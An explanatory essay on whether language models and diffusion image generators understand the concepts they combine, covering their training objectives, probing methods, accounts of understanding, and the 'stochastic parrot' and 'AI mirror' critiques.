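# Do text and image generators understand the concepts they combine?

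## How text and image generators work, and what understanding can mean

Text and image generators are computer programs that learn from large collections of human work and then produce more of the same kind. A language model is a neural network, which is a web of simple units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. An image generator produces a picture from a text description. Both kinds of program combine things that may never have appeared together in their training material. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) includes generated pictures of a dragon fruit in a karate belt and of a corgi living in a house made of sushi.

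People have long disputed whether the program that drew the dragon fruit has any understanding of belts, fruit or wearing things. Critics call such systems parrots, or mirrors of the people whose work they learned from. Others think the systems understand partly, or in their own way. The two sides disagree partly about the machines and partly about what "understand" means.

### Predicting the next token

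Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each one with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*) give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which are not the word's grammatical parts. The model turns each number into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. In the transformer, the design behind modern language models, a mechanism called attention lets each token's vector take in information from the others. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

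At the end the network gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability, here with w for a token:

P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training compares that prediction with the token that really came next. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability which the network gave to that token:

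loss = −ln P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the training text, "be" follows the words "To be or not to". If the network gave "be" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.05 the loss is about 3.00, and at 1 it is zero. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a vast body of text. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the network with the lowest total loss is the one that gives the training text as a whole the highest probability. The loss depends on the probability the network gave to the word the writer used, whether or not the writer's sentence was true.

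To produce text, the program picks a probable next token, appends it and feeds the longer sequence back in.

The fact that a system was trained this way doesn't show that it can only do word statistics. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction and yet produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This argument removes one reason to deny that a language model understands anything, but it gives no reason to think that it does.

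### Removing noise from a picture

Image generators mostly learn from a different exercise. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures step by step, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out a simple form of the training. Take a picture, with each pixel value scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Draw random noise ε from a bell curve, one value for each pixel value. Choose a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, and mix picture and noise in proportions that depend on the step:

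xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The clean picture is x₀ and the noisy one xₜ. The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where the picture has all but vanished. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and has to predict the noise. In a captioned version it also receives the caption, c, and the loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction ε̂:

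loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Suppose aₜ is 0.25, a pixel's true value is 0.8 and the noise drawn for it is −1. The noisy pixel is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 1, or about −0.47. A network that predicts noise of −0.9 incurs a loss of 0.01 on this pixel. Running the mixing formula backwards with that prediction gives an estimate of 0.63 for the original pixel, not far from 0.8. So predicting the noise amounts to guessing the original picture. Under light noise, the network can work out most of a pixel's value from its neighbours, but under heavy noise little of the picture remains, and the caption becomes the best clue to what was there.

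To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts part of the prediction and adds back a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps for each picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) greatly reduced the computation by running the procedure on a compressed version of the picture, which another network expands at the end. In a flow-based variant, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats as part of the same family, the network learns a velocity that carries a sample along a smooth path from noise to picture.

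A diffusion model can reproduce its training pictures. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained models on sets of increasing size and sorted their output by its distance from the training pictures and from other output. Models trained on few pictures reproduced them. As the sets grew, the models began to produce pictures that matched nothing in the training set but kept recurring in the output, and then mostly new pictures. Larger networks needed larger training sets to make this change, because they could store more. This is good evidence that diffusion models do more than copy. But "new" in Pham's experiments means far from every training picture on a numerical measure, and a picture of a new church front can pass that test without combining two concepts.

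### What the caption contributes

The network that removes noise cannot take in words directly, so a separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per token. The noise-removing network then uses these vectors through attention. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, it computes a query from each region of the half-finished picture and a key from each caption vector. How well a query matches a key determines how strongly that part of the caption affects that region.

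Developers also amplify the caption. During training they blank it out for a portion of the examples, 10% for instance, so that the network learns to predict noise without a caption as well. At generation the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = w × (prediction with caption) + (1 − w) × (prediction without)

If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.5 and 0.3 and w is 4, the program uses 1.1. Saharia and colleagues found that their system, Imagen, depended critically on this technique. Raising w made pictures fit their captions better, but it also made the pictures garish.

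Imagen's encoder was T5, a language model trained only on text, which the developers froze before training the image network. Enlarging the encoder improved the pictures and their fit to the captions much more than enlarging the image network did. In 2022 this suggested that it was mainly the encoder that worked out who wears what in a caption.

Later research suggests that newer image generators do much of the work of relating a caption's words to each other outside the text encoder. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vector with an average of the vectors that the word receives at the same position in unrelated sentences. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but loses all information about the words around it. They fed these stripped captions to three image generators built on transformers,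 without retraining them, and had another AI model compare the results with normally generated pictures. For most models and test sets, the judge rated the stripped version no worse in at least 65% of comparisons. Normally generated pictures scored 70% to 90% on the same measure. Two older generators, built on a type of network called a U-Net, scored only 0.2% and 4% with the stripped captions.

So in the newer generators, the image network often determines which box is white and which is black. But the rate fell to between 24% and 37% for prompts that asked for written words in the picture, and to between 41.5% and 57% for very long prompts. The measure is also comparative, so two pictures that got the caption equally wrong would count as a tie. *ORCA* (2026), a paper on a training method for these generators, argues that the encoder preserves the structure of the caption, but in a form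 that was shaped by language modelling and fits vision poorly, so colours still end up on the wrong objects.

### What "narrow" means, and what it leaves out

A narrow generative model produces only text or only images, and is trained on a single kind of data or on captioned pictures. A language model that has had only next-token training on text is a clear example. Imagen fits the definition less well, because its image network learned from captioned pictures but its text encoder had already learned from a far larger body of text without pictures. More recent image generators fit even less well. According to *GRAN-TED* (2025), a paper on text encoders, developers increasingly use full language models, or models that handle both text and images, as encoders.

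Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the most powerful systems of 2026 take in and produce images, audio or even video alongside text. Next-token prediction is only the first stage of their training. It yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on human rankings of its answers, and many also train it to work through problems before answering. The finished system can use tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment, and lists computer use and web browsing among the model's strengths. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, reports further gains in coding and computer use.

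Evidence about one kind of system therefore does not always apply to the other. If GPT-6 Astra fills in a tax form correctly, that does not show that predicting text is enough to learn what a tax is, because the model had much else to learn from. Similarly, if a 2022 image generator failed to put a red cube on a blue one, that does not show whether a system that can look at its own output and try again would also fail.

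### Concepts, and how to test for them

A concept is an ability to represent a kind of thing, property or relation and apply it to new cases. Someone who has the concept of a cube can picture one made of denim even if they have only seen wooden ones. Compositional generalisation is the corresponding ability with whole expressions, which is to handle new combinations of familiar elements correctly. For example, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Millière and Buckner distinguish an easier form, in which known words fill a familiar sentence structure in new ways, from a harder one, in which the structure itself is new.

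Testing for either requires a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given test. A model can perform well without the competence if the test questions were in its training data or a superficial cue gives the answers away. It can also perform badly for reasons unrelated to the competence. Long experience with people tells us roughly how their performance relates to their competence, but that experience may mislead us about machines. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system.

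Researchers can look inside a network with a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from the network's internal activity. For example, a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", and a probe might learn to tell from the activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change the internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the work that Millière and Buckner describe, erasing the information about whether the subject was singular or plural made the model worse at choosing the verb, so the model had been relying on it.

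They also propose a test that starts from mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly chooses a plural verb, and the probe shows that it had encoded the subject as plural. If resetting only that piece of activity to singular corrects the verb, there is some reason to say that the model had misrepresented the subject. Philosophers require, among other things, that a representation can be wrong, unlike a mere link in a causal chain.

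### Four accounts of understanding

None of these methods settles what understanding is. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) doesn't try to settle it either, but proposes stating the question as "Does system S understand target T?" Both S and T have to be specified. S might be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with a web browser, or the model and its user together. T might be English grammar, strawberries, or a particular patient. Evidence such as a test score might be what understanding consists in, or only a sign of it.

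On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on what is inside the system. The most popular candidate is a world model, an internal structure that mirrors relations in some domain and that the system uses. The system must use the structure because we would hesitate to credit a person with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if a scan found the law encoded in their brain but they regularly misapplied it. The account also requires reliable methods for reading a network's internals, and existing methods work only under limited conditions.

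On an *ability-based* account, understanding is the ability to do things such as make predictions, solve problems or answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This account fits the common practice in AI of judging systems by standard tests, called benchmarks. But it is hard to infer a general ability from a finite list of right answers, especially when developers have tuned a system to the test.

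Either account can add a requirement about history or experience. Under a history requirement, the model or ability must have come about through the right connection to its target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks that the system understands only the first Alex is treating history as part of understanding. Under an experience requirement, understanding something depends on having experienced it. A mother who tells her 13-year-old that she does not know what love is means that the girl lacks experience, not vocabulary. Chen and colleagues suspect that experience matters here mostly as a cause, because one may have to feel love to form an adequate representation of it, and that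 the understanding lies in the representation.

### The table and the equation

In their main example, two programs state how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes d = ½ × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a fall of two seconds, EQUATION returns 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air friction, which the observations in the table include, so LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right on one test and EQUATION gets 76%. Which program understands falling objects better?

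If understanding is the score on that test, LOOK-UP understands better, by seven points. But few people who favour an ability-based account need to rely on that test alone. For 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. If the test includes new cases like this, EQUATION comes out ahead on an ability-based account, and nobody has to inspect either program to establish that. The result then depends heavily on who chooses the cases. EQUATION would do terribly on a test made up of feathers, and a fair description of its ability might cover only objects falling in a vacuum.

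A model-based account favours EQUATION regardless of the scores, because EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, which is at best implicit in the table. On this account, the test result is only evidence, and here it favours the wrong program. The difference also matters in practice, because replacing g with the Moon's gravity, about 1.6, makes the formula give 3.2 metres for two seconds, while no change to a single table entry would have the same effect.

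Requirements on history distinguish the programs less clearly. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to real falling objects, friction included, and might count as understanding something narrow about them, though not gravity. The example leaves open how EQUATION was made. EQUATION's success suggests that measurements shaped it at some point, but people who picture different origins may reach different verdicts. A requirement of experience does not separate the programs, because nobody supposes that either one feels anything. Chen and colleagues think such a requirement might still explain why we credit a fluent speaker of Chinese, but not a person following a rule book, with understanding the language.

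Language models are not literally LOOK-UP. They memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point to evidence that the models have a limited capacity to memorise and that they write text found nowhere in their training data. This doesn't show that they are EQUATION, because a network could also answer new questions by blending its answers to similar old ones. Such a network would do well on questions close to its training data and worse on questions further from it.

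## The case that language models handle words without meaning

Experiments can test whether a network blends old answers or works out new ones. But some critics think no experiment could show that a language model understands words, because its training data lack something it would need to learn what words mean. Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They concluded that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. The language models of the day, BERT and GPT-2, look clumsy now, but the argument doesn't depend on their limitations.

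### Expressions and intents

Form, for Bender and Koller, is anything observable about language, such as ink on a page, the bytes of a file or the movements of a signer's hands. People produce forms for a purpose. They want to tell someone something, or have a window opened, or just be sociable, and Bender and Koller call such a purpose a communicative intent. They define meaning as the relation between the two:

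M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) such that people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. For example, one pair joins "Open the window!" to the wish to have a particular window open. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The intent may concern a window, a bank account, or an imaginary world, but it always concerns something outside language.

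Listeners get from an expression, e, to the speaker's intent, i, in two steps. An expression also has a standing meaning, which stays the same across all its uses, and a language such as English supplies a second relation, C, between expressions and their standing meanings. The speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent. The listener reconstructs the standing meaning, then uses the situation and a guess about the speaker's state of mind to work out the intent. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you put a hand inside your coat, though you wouldn't find that meaning in a dictionary. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects Bender and Koller's argument to the philosopher Paul Grice's similar distinction between linguistic meaning, which belongs to the expression, and speaker meaning, which is what someone intends by it on an occasion.

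Bender and Koller argue that the training text contains only expressions, without the intents that led people to write them or the things in the world against which anyone could check their standing meanings. A learner who sees only one side of a relation cannot work out how the two sides match. So a language model can learn how expressions pattern with other expressions, but not how they relate to intents or standing meanings. Bender and Koller borrow a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese.

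They accept that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so a network that tracks those contexts picks up a "reflection" of meaning that is useful in applications. But they deny that this reflection, however good, would amount to meaning itself.

### An octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

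O succeeds at first because most of the messages are small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A assumes that whoever sent the reply means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, O now fails because giving this advice requires mapping words onto real objects.

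Bender and Koller tried the plea on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives serviceable advice about bears and sticks, so the story's prediction has not held up. One reason may be that O learned only from the conversations of two islanders, while language models learn from survival guides, biology textbooks and other people's accounts of meeting bears. Bender and Koller had already argued that more text would not help, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But this argument assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise. EQUATION, the falling-object program, answers endlessly many questions without storing any of them. A network that had found similar regularities in text could give advice about a new bear without having memorised the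 reply, and the dispute would then be about whether it had learned meaning after all.

O, the octopus in the story, has plenty of communicative intents, since it is lonely, wants company and sets out to deceive. It lacks a connection between the islanders' words and the things those words refer to. The octopus therefore cannot illustrate the separate complaint that a language model has no intentions of its own.

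Bender and Koller also give a more controlled example, in which a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data includes no sample inputs or outputs, and no compiler, the software that turns code into something a machine can run. The model is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the meaning of a program that doubles a number and adds one includes the pairing of 3 with 7. The code contains symbols for doubling and adding, but it doesn't show the 7. In a companion example, the model learns from English text and a separate set of uncaptioned photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

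Bender and Koller admit that both tests look ridiculously unfair, but that is their point, since the unfairness comes from what the training data leave out. They say that the argument doesn't apply to systems whose data go beyond form, for example by pairing text with photographs, and that such systems might learn meaning to the extent that the data represent what people intended. An image generator that learns from captioned pictures therefore falls outside the argument, though a photograph of a dog shows little about why anyone wrote its caption.

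### The stochastic parrot

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the drawbacks of building ever larger language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discusses energy use, financial cost, the prejudices in text from the web and the difficulty of documenting enormous training sets. It uses the 2020 argument as a reason to distrust high scores on language tests and to worry about how readers interpret the models' text.

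The worry about readers leads up to the famous passage. When people talk, they share common ground, know that they share it, and keep track of one another's beliefs and purposes. Readers do some of this even with a stranger's text, by building a partial picture of whoever wrote it. According to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they can't help doing it with a machine's text too, although that text rests on no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. The coherence they find is their own contribution. A language model, in the paper's words, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means governed by chance.)

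One of the paper's examples shows why this mattered to Bender and her co-authors. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The Hebrew was fluent, so a reader could not tell from the text that it was wrong. For the same reason, they propose in a footnote that whether a system that steers its output has communicative intent should be judged by whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of that output.

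The passage combines several arguments, which the 2026 essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates: that language models lack the right internal process, that this kind of training can't produce understanding, and that language needs a social footing that machines don't have. Each can fail separately. If researchers found a working model of the world inside a network, for example, that would cast doubt on the first claim but not on the third. The essay objects that people with quite different commitments can all repeat the slogan and appear to agree.

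The artist Salvaggio (2026) examined the passage sentence by sentence and was mostly sympathetic, but found parts of it hard to accept. The paper bases its argument on the claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, yet much of the web consists of people doing just that. Salvaggio answers that the data preserve the form of this sharing but not the intent. He has more trouble with the claim that generated text isn't based on any model of the reader, because companies now use human ratings to tune their systems to an imagined reader. He doesn't think live data make much difference to meaning, however. A chatbot with access to a timetable can confirm that a train has left, but the model still receives that information as text, like any other prompt.

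Bender's comments suggest that she doesn't offer the phrase as separate evidence. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she calls it "a way to make vivid" the idea that these systems don't understand. The argument behind the phrase is still mostly the one from 2020.

Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's four authors, returned to the phrase in a March 2026 post. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she does not count "AI systems" as stochastic parrots, and she defends the phrase as a protection against "anthropomorphic traps", the habit of treating software as human. The essay replies that this justification is new, which seems only partly right, since the 2021 paper devotes pages to readers who see a mind behind fluent text. Mitchell's restriction of the phrase to language models is more important. Bender and Koller had also defined a language model as a system trained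 only to predict strings. That definition excludes a product that searches the web, runs code and has learned from human ratings.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not pick out any coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess or transcribes speech. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing computer systems by what people build and use them for, and avoiding flattering metaphors about cognition. This advice is useful for anyone who reads claims about machine understanding. But it would be circular to use it as an argument against such claims, because the two sides disagree about whether "understands" is only a metaphor here.

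### Does the definition decide the answer?

Bender and Koller argue that text can't teach meaning because meaning involves something outside language and text is only language. Their conclusion doesn't follow from the definition of meaning alone, since the definition only specifies what a learner has to find out. They also need the claim that text gives too little evidence to find it out, and that claim could be false. A detective, for example, can infer a motive from a letter even though the motive is something outside the letter.

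Bender and Koller can reasonably reply that the detective reads the letter with a great deal of knowledge about people, money and jealousy, while O starts with none. Someone who knows neither the code nor the subject of the messages is much worse off than someone who lacks only the code. The question is then how much a learner with no prior knowledge of the world can get from the internal patterns of text, which no definition can settle.

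Other parts of the argument depend more on how Bender and Koller define meaning. They say that O, the octopus in their thought experiment, could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. If understanding "coconut" requires this, a system that takes only text as input fails by definition, whatever its network contains. Whether words can refer to things less directly depends on one's theory of reference, and Millière and Buckner think the whole dispute depends on such background commitments. Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning is its role in inferences, and text is full of inferences. Bender and Koller reply that they made their definition as general as they could, and that an account of meaning confined to language leaves out what people use language for.

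Bender and Koller's treatment of machine translation shows how their definition can protect their conclusion from contrary evidence. In 2020 researchers were training translation systems on separate bodies of text in two languages, with no translated examples and string prediction as the only task. Bender and Koller concede that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their claim. They then draw the "perhaps surprising" consequence that accurate translation doesn't require understanding after all. This position is consistent, but they also made a prediction about machines, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. That prediction loses much of its content if each success can be taken to show that one more task never needed understanding.

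Grice distinguished the standing meaning of a sentence from what a speaker intends by it. A model that reliably works out what follows from "The window is open" and what would make it false may understand the sentence's standing meaning fairly well, while knowing nothing about why the speaker said it. Bender and Koller deny that a model can learn either from linguistic form alone. Their case is stronger for intent, which varies with the speaker and the occasion, than for standing meaning, which is the same for everyone who speaks the language and is reflected in billions of sentences.

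Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many tasks. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason to think that they couldn't. They concluded that scepticism about future models may be premature.

### What a learner can get from assertions

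Programmers often write checks into their code. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" stops the program if x is not 3. Because programmers want their checks to pass, most of these lines state something true, so the Java code on GitHub does contain some evidence of what programs do. Ordinary writing can contain similar evidence. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" links two descriptions of one animal, and if people tend to write true sentences, the text is evidence of which descriptions refer to the same thing.

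Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far such evidence could take a perfect learner. They replace the text with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of one kind without error. The learner names two expressions, e and e′, and a context κ, which is the text on either side. The oracle reports whether the expressions have the same value there:

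ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The double brackets stand for the value of an expression in its context. The learner may ask any finite number of questions, and must then give each expression a code. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, takes two codes and a context and must decide whether the two expressions have the same value. If this program is right in every context for every language in a class, the learner has *emulated* the meanings of that class.

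The first theorem supports learning from text for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as "2+6" always has the value 8. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order. To find the code for "2+2", it asks the oracle whether "2+2" equals each string in turn, and the code is the position of the first match. If the list begins 1, 2, 3, 4, the code is 4, and "3+1" gets the same code. Expressions with equal values always get equal codes, and the search always ends because the list includes the expression itself. The learner can therefore group all arithmetic expressions correctly by value without being told what "+" does. But the codes are only positions on a list, so the learner still has nothing that connects the fourth position to four apples.

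The second theorem is a negative result. In real code, the value of "x" depends on what came earlier, and Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages that use this fact. Each language has a hidden number, M, which may be infinite. Its programs use a check, "leq()", to test whether a stated number n is less than M. The learner has to work out when "leq()" has the same value as "True".

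Suppose that M is infinite. Every time the learner asks whether "leq()" equals "True", the oracle answers yes. The learner must eventually stop. Suppose it has tried no number above 1,000 by then. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001, so it produces the same codes in both cases, and the second program gives the same verdicts. For n = 5,000, those verdicts must be wrong in one of the two languages, because 5,000 is less than infinity but not less than 1,001. Asking more questions doesn't help, because there is always a finite M just above the largest number tried.

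Merrill and colleagues think this strengthens Bender and Koller's case. The theorem does show that perfect information about which expressions are equal can leave meaning undetermined. But the learner fails only if n has no upper limit. As they note in a footnote, if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeated halving, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. A person who saw only the results of such checks would also be stuck unless someone told them M, because nobody can tell from finitely many results whether a hidden threshold is infinite.

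The standard is also strict, because it allows no errors, while we credit people with knowing a language even though they make mistakes. Merrill and colleagues leave a more tolerant standard to future work. They say that they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect a similar result to hold there, because the meaning of a word such as "that" can depend on what is happening around the speaker, which questions about text alone would not reveal. An infallible oracle also provides more information than any collection of text. So neither defenders nor critics of language models can simply extend the result that favors their side to English.

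Bender and Koller anticipated the point about checks in code. They agree that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such checks, but only if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would give it partial grounding as well as form. This seems to underrate next-token training. After the text "assert 2 + 3 ==", a network lowers its loss by giving "5" a high probability, and nobody has to tell it what "assert" is for. This limits their argument somewhat, whether such checks count as grounding or as form. If they count as partial grounding, then ordinary code and prose contain some grounding too, and hardly any real training set is pure form. If they count as form, then form carries more evidence of meaning than the Java example suggests.

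### From the training to the trained system

Millière and Buckner argue that people commit the "redescription fallacy" when they conclude that a language model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict the next one. They say these people mistake the training objective for its result and overlook the later stages of training, which tune the model for other purposes.

Bender and Koller may not commit the fallacy, because they reason mainly from what the data contain and not from what the loss rewards. Millière and Buckner themselves accept that the data and the objective plausibly limit what a model can learn, and that mathematicians can prove some limits before any training starts. For example, one could safely predict that a network trained only on black-and-white photographs would not learn which fruits are red. Bender and Koller claim to have found a similar gap in text. The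 dispute is about whether they have, since text, unlike those photographs, contains many descriptions of the colour of fruit.

The parrot passage is easier to challenge. It describes a trained language model as a device that stitches forms together by probability "without any reference to meaning", but the training procedure does not establish that. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether it only stitches forms together or also represents something about bears and ropes. Critics can fairly answer that they are describing what the generated text is based on, as Salvaggio reads the passage, and that elaborate internal representations would not give the machine anything to say or anyone to say it to. That defense, however, makes the claim one about intent and accountability, which does not show that the network lacks information about the world.

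The critics can reply that their 2020 argument never covered the later stages of training. Bender and Koller allowed that other kinds of data could teach "some aspects of meaning". This reply keeps the argument sound, but it leaves out most of the systems that people use in 2026. The accountability test from 2021 covers more of them. Human ratings can make a chatbot more polite and more accurate without making it answerable for anything, and the chatbot fails the test if the company behind it disclaims responsibility for the output. Yet accountability is a poor measure of understanding, because a child may understand a remark perfectly well without being answerable for it.

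### Right by chance

Bender has gone further in public. In a Harvey Mudd College lecture, covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false, because language models can get better at arithmetic with training, while a Magic 8 ball's answers stay random. More charitably, she may have meant that models are trained to predict the next token, not to be truthful, so they produce true and false sentences in the same way. That is a fair description of a model trained to imitate text, although imitating writers who mostly try to be right will favour right answers, as the checks in code show.

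The claim that language models handle words without meaning fits the newer reasoning models less well. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how developers train them. In mathematics and programming, a separate program can check the model's answers and reward it for correct ones. Because the training selected for correct answers, they are not accidents. When in use, the model can also try one approach, detect a mistake in its own text and switch to another.

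Kempt and Lavie think that Bender and her co-authors were right about early language models, but that the parrot metaphor should now be dropped because newer models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own output. They also worry that people who picture a parrot will underestimate the systems, and so be more vulnerable to them and less inclined to regulate them. The 2021 paper's best-known phrase would then work against the paper's purpose. They still do not conclude that the models understand. They hold that the models reason by imitating the outward process of reasoning, without grounding or common sense, and that this makes the reasoning brittle. If they are right, good reasoning is weaker evidence of understanding in models than in people, and a critic can drop the parrot metaphor and still argue that models handle words without meaning.

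Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, defend the parrot metaphor and reject the suggestion that improved performance calls for a milder critique. They agree that the argument shouldn't be about whether language models work. They ask instead in what sense the models work and who is worse off for it, and they think that the metaphor, used precisely, identifies what people give up when they hand their thinking to statistical pattern-matching. Used this way, better test results don't count against the metaphor. But the argument is then about users rather than the machine, and someone could accept everything Ray and Guest say about what users lose while believing that the machine understands a good deal.

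## The case that generative models only reflect human understanding

Critics who call generative models mirrors concede more than critics who call them parrots, because they accept that a chatbot's essay displays understanding. But they attribute that understanding to the people whose work went into the training data. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) gives the best-known version of this view in *The AI Mirror*. She argues that a system that has learned from human thought and behaviour is not a second mind, just as the figure in a bathroom mirror is not a second body, or even a poor copy of one.

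### A face in the glass

In a 2024 interview with New Humanist, Vallor compared the algorithm to the surface of a mirror and the training data to the light that falls on it. Training improves the surface until the model's output shows the same patterns as the text it was trained on. The output looks like thought in the way that a reflection looks like a face, but a reflected face, she told Nautilus, has no warmth or depth.

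Vallor's comparison of generative models to mirrors doesn't by itself show that the models only reflect human understanding. A reflection of a body isn't a body, because light doesn't carry weight or warmth. But a copied proof is still a proof, and a calculator's sums are real sums, although people designed the calculator. Vallor therefore needs a reason to think that understanding is more like a body's warmth than like a proof.

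Vallor argues that minds depend on hormones, nerves and even gut bacteria, as well as on the brain. A single trained model can pilot a thousand robots, whereas she says she *is* her body rather than its pilot. She also told Nautilus that thinking is a set of experiences, so thinking without experience is like water without hydrogen. She says that what engineers call a concept in a language model is only a statistical map of associations. She doesn't rule out machine minds in principle, but she thinks nobody is building them now.

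If thinking is a kind of experience, a system without experience doesn't think, whatever it can do. That settles the matter only for those who think understanding requires experience. The remark about concepts applies more widely but is less secure. A network that stores information as a "statistical map" might still be able to use that map to recognise a kind of thing and deal with new cases of it.

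Vallor's evidence from behaviour is a puzzle about taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. When researchers asked only how to take a goat across, the models of 2024 suggested a series of pointless trips. She concluded in New Humanist that models only ever mirror common patterns, "even when they get the answer right". The failures do show that these models sometimes answered a familiar puzzle instead of the one in the prompt. But a system could apply a rule in some cases and fall back on a familiar pattern in others, so wrong answers alone can't show how the models reached the right ones.

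### The ethical argument is separate

Much of *The AI Mirror* is about ethics. Vallor warns that people give up power when they let software decide who gets a job, medical treatment or a prison sentence. She also thinks that systems trained on past data will repeat old patterns when people need new ones. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this contrast between prediction and moral imagination her most original claim.

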